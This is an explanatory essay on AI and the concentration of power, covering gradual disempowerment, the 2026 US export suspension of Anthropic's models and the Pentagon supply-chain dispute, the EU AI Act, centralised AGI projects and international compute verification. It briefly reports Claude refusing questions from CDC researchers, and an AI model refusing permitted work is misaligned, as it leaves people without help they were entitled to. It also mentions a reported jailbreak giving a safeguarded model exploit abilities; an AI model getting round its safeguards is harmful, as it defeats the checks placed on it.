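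AI could make popular resistance less threatening and easier to repress. A strike does little damage to a factory that runs without workers, and automated surveillance makes it easier to find the organisers. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between capital and labour that has existed throughout history. Economic and political elites would then have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms, such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He also expects that AI companies could absorb large parts of the economy and become so important to national security that they merge with the state. Such a company could punish a foreign country by cutting off its access to essential applications.

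Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. The closest precedent he finds is colonialism's effect on indigenous societies. But there one society destroyed another, so it is weak evidence about whether a democracy's elite would turn on its own voters, who share its schools, language and often family ties. He thinks those ties could weaken too, as elites withdrew from the rest of society.

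*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. Their governments depend less on citizens' taxes and can use the resource money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would likewise lose much of its financial reason to look after its citizens.

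Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on company profits. A general strike that stops half of all wages costs it 40% of its revenue, so it probably negotiates. If wage taxes supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 5%. The strikers then have less bargaining power because the government can wait much longer, particularly if the strike doesn't reduce company profits.

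Resource-rich states are imperfect evidence of how AI would affect democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the government's source of revenue. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil contributes to authoritarian rule in countries that have both. But even the richest oil monarchy needs human police and soldiers. A government with AI could do without many of them as well, and no existing country provides evidence of what would happen then.

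Competition between AI developers would not solve this problem. Carvalho points out that the leading companies' power depends on how hard it is for others to catch up, but the loss of mutual dependence does not. Ten competing developers could replace a country's workers as thoroughly as one, and might do it faster because competition would lower the price of automation. The profits would go to more shareholders, but a person with only labour to sell would be in the same position.

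The whole argument could fail if adoption is slow or incomplete. Amadori and colleagues describe the replacement doctrine, a broad set of views on which AI takes over many human tasks without fundamentally changing civilisation. Some of its supporters expect only partial automation. Forecasts vary widely, even within one survey cited by 80,000 Hours. Leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance for all human *occupations* only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is mostly a reason to give little weight to either date.

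Slow adoption would give voters and legislatures more time, but power could shift long before AI could do every job. A repressive government would only need to automate enough of the police, the censors and the tax office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions kept making decisions at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Uneven adoption may be worse than fast adoption, because a security service that bought the newest systems every few months would gain an advantage over a court that took three years to approve new software, even if the economy as a whole changed slowly.

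### Understanding events and coordinating a response

People can resist a concentration of power only if they notice it and can act together. Hadshar is concerned that AI could damage both abilities. The amount of information may grow so fast that nobody can keep up without AI to filter it, and the companies that own the filters could influence what people see. She thinks a few professions matter more here than the general public. If journalists rely on AI to find stories, or supreme court judges rely on it to analyse information, a small bias in those systems could affect many decisions.

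80,000 Hours gives a hypothetical example in which a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council runs economic models to assess the plan, using systems that one of the companies built. The models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, so the president drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers get persuasive arguments for the merger, since those advisers come from the same two companies. No one disobeys the president or censors a newspaper, and the president still has the power to block the merger, but has no independent way to learn whether the prediction is true.

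Qureshi objected that people who know an answer comes from AI would be sceptical of what it tells them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead developed habits for deciding what to trust. She conceded that if AI information became extremely bad, people might stop using it and avoid some of the worst outcomes. The greater danger is a source that is accurate about the weather, medicine and train times but slightly misleading about its owner.

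AI may also make oversight much better. An auditor could use it to read every contract a ministry signs instead of a small sample, and a court could use it to clear its backlog or find a contradiction in a million documents. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could bring greater transparency and more direct democracy by making it easier to combine many people's preferences. Hadshar favours better tools for making sense of the world and wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI. If such tools helped a large, scattered majority coordinate, that majority could become more powerful than ever.

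She also recognizes that plotters could use the same coordination tools. How much AI improves oversight also depends on who has the better system. An auditor with last year's model may not find fraud that a ministry concealed with this year's, and an auditor whose only model comes from the company under investigation is in a worse position. Even if AI helps courts write better-reasoned judgments, they still need officials, or the systems that replaced them, to comply. AI can therefore strengthen the institutions that discover abuses without strengthening the people who have to stop them.

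Qureshi found it hard to see why people in a country like the United States would let anyone take away political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote, but she imagines a future in which a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe. In that future, party insiders rely on biased AI to choose candidates who approve of the big technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the most generous payments, and they are content because they are getting richer.

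That scenario is coherent but requires a lot to go wrong at once. Voters who can still elect a government can elect one that taxes the companies, breaks them up or takes them over. Hadshar's scenario could happen only if no party finds it worthwhile to offer voters that choice, or if the information they see makes that choice look foolish. Outsiders still sometimes win elections in rich democracies, despite lobbying and party insiders.

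### Disempowerment that nobody plans

Most of the accounts so far involve someone who wants power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a process that could happen without any such person. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, wages make up around 60% of national income and consumer spending around 70%, so businesses have to pay workers and please customers.

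AI would weaken the second reason even if every system did exactly what its user asked. Companies that keep human managers lose business to competitors whose AI decides faster and more cheaply, and countries that keep human analysts fall behind rivals that replace them with AI. Parents and employers spend less on training people for jobs that may soon disappear, which makes people less capable and AI more attractive. Each decision is reasonable for whoever makes it, but together they could lead to an economy that grows quickly while ordinary people have less and less say in what it produces. In the extreme case, no human group has much say, including the executives and ministers nominally in charge.

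Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as well as correct it. A state can tax a company, and public opinion can turn against a government, but the tobacco industry also used its money for decades to influence both policy and culture. Corrections can also create new dependence. If AI eliminates most wages, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it for income, so it gains economic leverage over them and they lose theirs over it.

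Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for leaving out opposition. He argues that its feedback loops all make matters worse and its society drifts toward catastrophe with little resistance, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and respond. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise provoke mass movements, political conflict and sudden changes of direction before the technology arrives.

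Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs to give resistance a larger place. They do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. That explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't establish that it would fail, and workers have won concessions from rich industries before. However, they did so partly by withholding their labour, which would lose its value in this scenario. Conflict also doesn't always restore democratic checks. A government frightened by unrest might buy more surveillance, and the groups that organised first might be the ones that already had the best AI.

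Even if a small group did escape its checks, its rule might not last. Qureshi raised the examples of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both of which fell. Hadshar replied that rivals contributed a lot to both collapses. Other powers conquered Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries that organised themselves differently. A single power that controlled the world would face neither danger. A few powers might also use AI to enforce an agreement to divide the world permanently, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible. Without either arrangement, a country that lost its democratic checks would still have competitors, and its citizens could see that people elsewhere lived under better governments.

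## How much control over AI can a democratic government take for itself?

A group that already runs a government can gain a good deal of control over frontier AI without a coup, through its legal powers over the companies that build it. US federal officials used several of these powers in 2026. In one evening, they caused a company to withdraw two models from all its customers. They also shut the company out of defence contracts, but did not get it to accept the military uses it had refused.

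### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises other developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

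The Commerce Department acted under national-security export controls, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). These rules mainly stop companies from sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, but American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An order restricting foreigners' access to a product could therefore end Americans' access too.

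Mythos is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that it said gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Both companies had something to gain, since Amazon also sells competing models and Anthropic wanted its product back on the market. The government gave no details of the danger in its letter, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

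Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of federal agencies. A company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but its model stays offline during the case unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June the department let it release Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although Congress had never passed a law requiring such approval.

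For a few days, officials decided which American institutions could use Mythos. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, but the objection is also constitutional, because an official who approves customers could leave courts, newspapers or opposition politicians off the list without giving a reason. There is no evidence that anyone did this in June. But the original order, as worded, cut off the non-American staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped to test Fable's safeguards.

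Speed is the best argument for such a power. If a jailbreak let anyone attack hospitals or power grids, a government could not sensibly wait months for a judge. This suspension also lasted only 18 days. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in a statute. In June, though, the company had to persuade the same officials who had issued the order. A statute could allow an immediate order and still require the department to give its evidence to a court within, say, a week.

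### The dispute over military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to terms in its agreements with Anthropic that prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws.

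According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that the government, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. There is a democratic case for this, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. However, "all lawful uses" includes anything that legislators haven't yet thought to forbid, and the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows. A secret surveillance programme may run for years before a court sees it.

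*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a later ruling by the same court, recounts that on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry toward national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

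Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the department keep risky suppliers out of its contracts. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California. The other came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

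On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the government acted. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and one wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin cancelled the first designation and the ban on unrelated business. She did not order the department to buy from Anthropic and said it was free to choose another supplier.

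The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the second statute does not require bad intent. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence its behaviour. The dissenting judge would have required malice under both statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

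The majority's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The department reasonably feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. But Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the evidence suggested malice.

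The two courts may both be right about their differently worded statutes, but they gave incompatible accounts of why the government acted. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the speech and the designation, which it held followed from the failed contract talks. The disagreement matters to every company that might criticise its largest customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, raises the question of whether a cloud provider would now become a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off a government that did not pay its bills.

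On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November, and the government's appeal in the California case was open in October. The second designation therefore remains in place even though Anthropic won its challenge to the first. Congress could settle part of the dispute by changing the law. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of a July court hearing, a defence bill then before Congress would bar officials from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

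Anthropic's refusal probably did not prevent the uses it objected to. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the department could go to them. Competition protects a government against one supplier's veto, but it also makes that supplier's refusal a weaker check on the government. Punishing Anthropic can still change what other companies do. Anthropic had the money to spend months in court, but a start-up that depended on military contracts might have accepted the terms before the deadline.

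### A voluntary accord and the states' own laws

The administration also sought promises from the industry. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

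Without a new statute, a body of this kind has only the powers that existing law gives the president and the agencies. It could still be effective, because a company that has watched the government suspend one product and blacklist its maker may find it hard to refuse a request from the White House. But if officials enforce a promise through private pressure, courts have no formal decision to review. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are customers for frontier AI, so he might be tempted to judge a model by how useful it is to them.

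State legislatures remain an obstacle to federal control. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous, and to draft a federal statute that would override state AI laws.

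An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53, for instance, remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or California repeals it. A challenger could argue in court that a state law burdens interstate trade too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's pork rules even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The threat to states' funding may work better, because a poor state might give up a law even if it would have won in court.

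A single federal law would at least spare developers contradictory state rules, but its effect on the concentration of power would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress replaced them with federal duties, control would move from the states to the federal government. Without such duties, most of that control would move to the companies.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union set out its regulator's powers in advance in the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Under the act, the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, testing models, ordering developers to reduce serious risks, and restricting models or removing them from the European market. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a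 risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies can also challenge other binding decisions, but a decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

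If the Commission had wanted Fable off the European market, it would have had to state its grounds and normally give Anthropic at least ten working days to respond. The rules make an exception for urgent cases, so the model might still have gone offline the same evening. But Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have contested them in a court with clear authority to hear the case.

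The European arrangement also has gaps. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon dispute. Member states retain those powers, and some use AI for policing and intelligence. The Commission is also a political executive that negotiates trade with the United States, and it could be lenient with an American developer to avoid a tariff dispute. By December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to learn how independently it will use them.

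### A single national project

The American government showed in 2026 that it could stop a company from selling a model, but it still depended on private developers to build one. Some proposals would go much further and put the state in charge of development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive field. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies and give their supplies priority. That would speed up the work without necessarily merging the companies into one project.

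In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the president could bring about a merger by using the Defense Production Act to require companies to accept government contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took all the available chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the companies remained in private hands. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act permits this without approval from Congress or the courts. Hegseth threatened to use the same act against Anthropic in February.

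People who favour a single AI project expect better security and less racing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. But a government could give that help to several companies, so the security argument for a merger requires showing that one project is easier to protect than several.

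In a hypothetical case where five developers each face an independent 10% risk that a foreign state steals their weights, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer. But it would hold the country's best model and most of its researchers, so foreign spies would concentrate on it. If their extra effort raises its risk to 41%, the advantage disappears. The advantage is also smaller if all five developers use the same chips and software, because one flaw could expose them all. Forethought's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) likewise finds the effect on security unclear, since a merger might provoke larger attacks earlier.

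The argument about racing is better supported. The lead in AI changes so often that a developer that stopped for three months to investigate a danger would probably fall behind. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could apply one set of thresholds for pausing. She expects the project to need those thresholds because nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's.

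Centralising AI development in a single American project would reduce racing only if the project's leaders were more worried about an accident than about China. The review commission proposed its programme to win a race with China, and such a project might be less willing to stop than a company worried about an accident. Forethought adds that a merger could also make China speed up. The two governments could agree to slow down together, but they wouldn't need a single American project to do so, and having one wouldn't guarantee an agreement. Whether centralisation reduces racing therefore depends on whether competition among American companies is more dangerous than competition with China.

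The argument against a single project is that it would remove rivals and outside witnesses. Forethought's essay tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. The disputes of 2026 give that view some support. Anthropic could publish its account of the June order within hours and point to a competitor's model that did the same thing. In the military dispute, it had its own lawyers and evidence, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. A government laboratory would not sue its own government. Its staff could resign or complain, but secrecy laws might stop them from telling the public why.

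Members of Congress and inspectors can obtain security clearances, so how concerning a project's secrecy is depends on how many of them learn what the project is doing and whether they can act on it. The original Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in 1945. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee overseeing the bomb. Many of the project's scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan, but their petitions did not prevent its use.

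Her paper takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea. It proposes seven features that would make one safer:

- Staff report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
- Any technical worker can halt a training run, but longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. The president can also order a halt.
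- A civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, decides whether to train larger models or put a new one to work inside the project.
- Internal auditors examine the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and plans for emergencies such as stolen weights, a foreign attack or an internal power grab.
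- A team outside the core project develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board sets limits on what AI systems may do when they carry out the project's own research.

The board is the most important of these for democratic control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling its appointments on those of the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear-weapons facilities. The president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. She also wants a supermajority for the riskiest decisions. If that means four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone. This protection would be much weaker if the president could dismiss members freely, or if two seats stayed empty and the rules counted only the members present.

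These features mainly guard against accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. To keep the board from becoming too powerful, she limits it as far as possible to technical safety and gives decisions about strategy to others. A model that reliably helped a president spy on opponents could pass the board's tests, because it would be doing what its operator asked. Stopping that would require a body with the authority to judge how the government uses the model, such as a court that could see the project's records or a congressional committee that could cut off the project's funding.

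Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, could find such abuses and report them to Congress, but a president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them within days of returning to office in January 2025. In an industry with several developers, a dismissed inspector might still find a rival company able to test the government's claims. If a single project held all the frontier models and the chips needed to make more, no such company would exist, and Congress would have to fund years of construction before a new one could catch up.

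## What kinds of international oversight body have been proposed?

If a president dismissed every domestic watchdog over a national AI project, a body based in another country might still be able to ask questions about it. How much that would help depends on the body's powers. A panel of scientists can publish a warning and an inspector can report an undeclared data centre, but neither can stop a company from training a model. Some proposals would also give an international body the power to stop training.

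An early paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), lists eight tasks that might need to be done internationally, such as setting standards and monitoring compliance, and groups them under four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check whether states follow them. A "collaborative" would spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project would pool researchers and computing power.

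Later proposals divided the governance organisation in two, because auditing a country's regulator is a very different job from inspecting its data centres. They also added two ideas missing from the original four: a joint project with a monopoly on frontier AI, and a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. That leaves five main kinds of body:

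| Body | Main power | Members | Trigger | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publishes assessments | States, which nominate experts | A schedule or a request | Published research and whatever developers volunteer | None |
| Certifier of states | Sets minimum standards and certifies regulators | States, perhaps with firms and civil society | A state applies or its audit falls due | Audits of laws and regulators | Members restrict trade with uncertified states |
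| Inspectorate | Monitors data centres | States | A state declares a site, or evidence points to a hidden one | Chip records, cameras and visits | Reports to other states, which decide what to do |
| Joint project | Builds or studies frontier AI | The states that fund it | A vote of its board | Internal controls, plus inspectors if it has a monopoly | Loss of access; under a monopoly, members outlaw rivals |
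| Prohibition treaty | Forbids training above a limit | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | A training run or group of chips exceeds a set size | On-site inspectors, chip registers and spying | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

### A panel that only assesses

The usual model for a scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is a body of this kind.

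An AI panel would have less research to rely on than a climate panel. Climate scientists can point to an established discipline when a government dislikes their findings, but research on the risks of advanced AI was still limited in 2023. Ho and colleagues worry that politics could influence the panel's conclusions where research is lacking, especially if governments choose the experts. A panel with members from many countries would have more legitimacy but might find it harder to agree on anything useful.

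Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC publishes a full assessment roughly every six or seven years, while the lead in frontier AI has recently changed about every seven weeks. Shorter, more frequent reports would help, but they wouldn't give the panel access to unreleased models. Without the power to demand documents, the panel would learn about a dangerous capability when the developer chose to disclose it or when someone misused it.

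Even so, stronger bodies may need such a panel. If a treaty imposes duties once a model can do something dangerous, rival governments need someone they all trust to judge whether it can.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify that states regulate AI to an agreed standard, an approach called jurisdictional certification. The organization would deal mainly with governments, and each state's own regulator would deal with the companies.

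Under their sample standard, each state would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any frontier model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would also need a licence to operate as a developer, which it could get only by showing that its systems were secure and that it had followed earlier rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need a third licence. Data centre operators could not rent computing to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

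The organisation would then audit the state, checking whether the legislature had adopted the standard and whether the regulator could enforce it. The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' defences against money laundering on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. For AI, an auditor might ask how many training plans the regulator had examined and whether it had rejected any.

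Countries would want the certificate because member states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments, but it doesn't ground planes. The US aviation regulator separately assesses whether foreign governments meet the standards, and can bar airlines from countries that don't.

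States often avoid punishing each other because doing so also harms them, and each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade limits a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default. They concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

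The threat of an import ban has a serious weakness, because it is least effective against the countries that lead in AI. Europe could exclude a small country's AI products with little disruption, but if the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to give up products made with most of the world's leading models. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, because programmers now use AI to write ordinary software, and a car or a washing machine could contain code from an uncertified model without any visible sign of it.

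The main attraction of certification is that a country's most sensitive information stays within its borders. An international inspector who examined a leading laboratory could learn how to copy its work, and some states might join partly for that reason. Under certification, American officials would examine American developers. Smaller countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but they would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

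The governing board could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI while also representing others that the technology affects. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations, become an independent non-profit or combine public and private members. Their proposal excludes AI that governments build for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A national project under a defence ministry would therefore fall outside it, even if the project had absorbed every private developer in the country.

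*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes regulating access to models through a treaty organisation of governments and large technology companies. Governments would have a veto over basic ethical standards. The organisation would keep a central register of powerful application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. Companies offering these APIs would sign a contract with the organisation. Member states would enforce the rules, and companies that broke them could lose their access keys.

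Bayer acknowledges that a superintelligent system could act through people without using an API. Open-weight models are a more immediate gap, since they can run without an external connection that the organisation could cut off. Her scheme also would not restrict training, so it could do little about a company that kept its best model for internal use.

### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material and facilities, and the agency compares the declaration with its own measurements. It counts and weighs material, seals containers, watches sites with cameras and takes samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature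 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

An AI inspectorate would track chips and data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, that chips report on their own use through tamper-resistant systems, and that auditors visit data centres. Satellite images and electricity records could help find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes that inspectors compare data centres with their design plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, which could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

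The IAEA has found serious violations, including undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. Member states helped by passing on satellite images and other intelligence. But the agency's inspectors cannot arrest anyone or close a plant. They report to its board, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where governments decide what to do. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, also acquired them.

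The treaty also lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and exempts them from the full inspections that apply to others. Those five share an interest in stopping anyone else from getting a bomb, which makes the agency easier to run. The same arrangement for AI would exempt the United States and China, and so nearly all frontier AI. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to start with these two countries, which are the most able to refuse it.

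Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better precedent than the IAEA. For 13 years under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving designated factories, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside the factories. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. These measurements would show whether the chips were in use, but probably not what they were computing.

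How AI chips are being used is the hardest thing to verify. Instruments can measure the physical difference between uranium enriched for a bomb and fuel for an ordinary power plant. But an AI chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to find the chips and then learn how their owner uses them.

One method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs far faster connections than answering questions does, so slow connections would make large training runs impractical. Another method is for an inspector to repeat part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model during training and declares the steps between them. The inspector takes one copy, repeats the declared steps and checks whether the result matches the next copy. A mismatch could mean that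 the operator ran something else, although small differences between machines can also change the result.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but laborious and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include destroying sample chips to test them and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because greater access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, an inspector can stay in a data centre if its chips can't reliably report their own use. This solution is politically difficult because a government would have to tolerate foreign officials inside its most valuable data centres.

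Software is also much easier to copy than fissile material. Inspectors can stop someone from building a bomb by removing enough of their plutonium. But by the time inspectors find a finished model and seize the chips that trained it, someone may already have copied its weights onto an ordinary drive.

The amount of computation that inspectors must look for also keeps shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 operations today will need about 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has not fallen like that, so nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold for decades.

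Developers may also learn to train a large model across many sites too small to stand out in satellite photographs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could still expose such a project. The records would work best for new chips, because few factories make them. Chips sold before the records began would be harder to trace.

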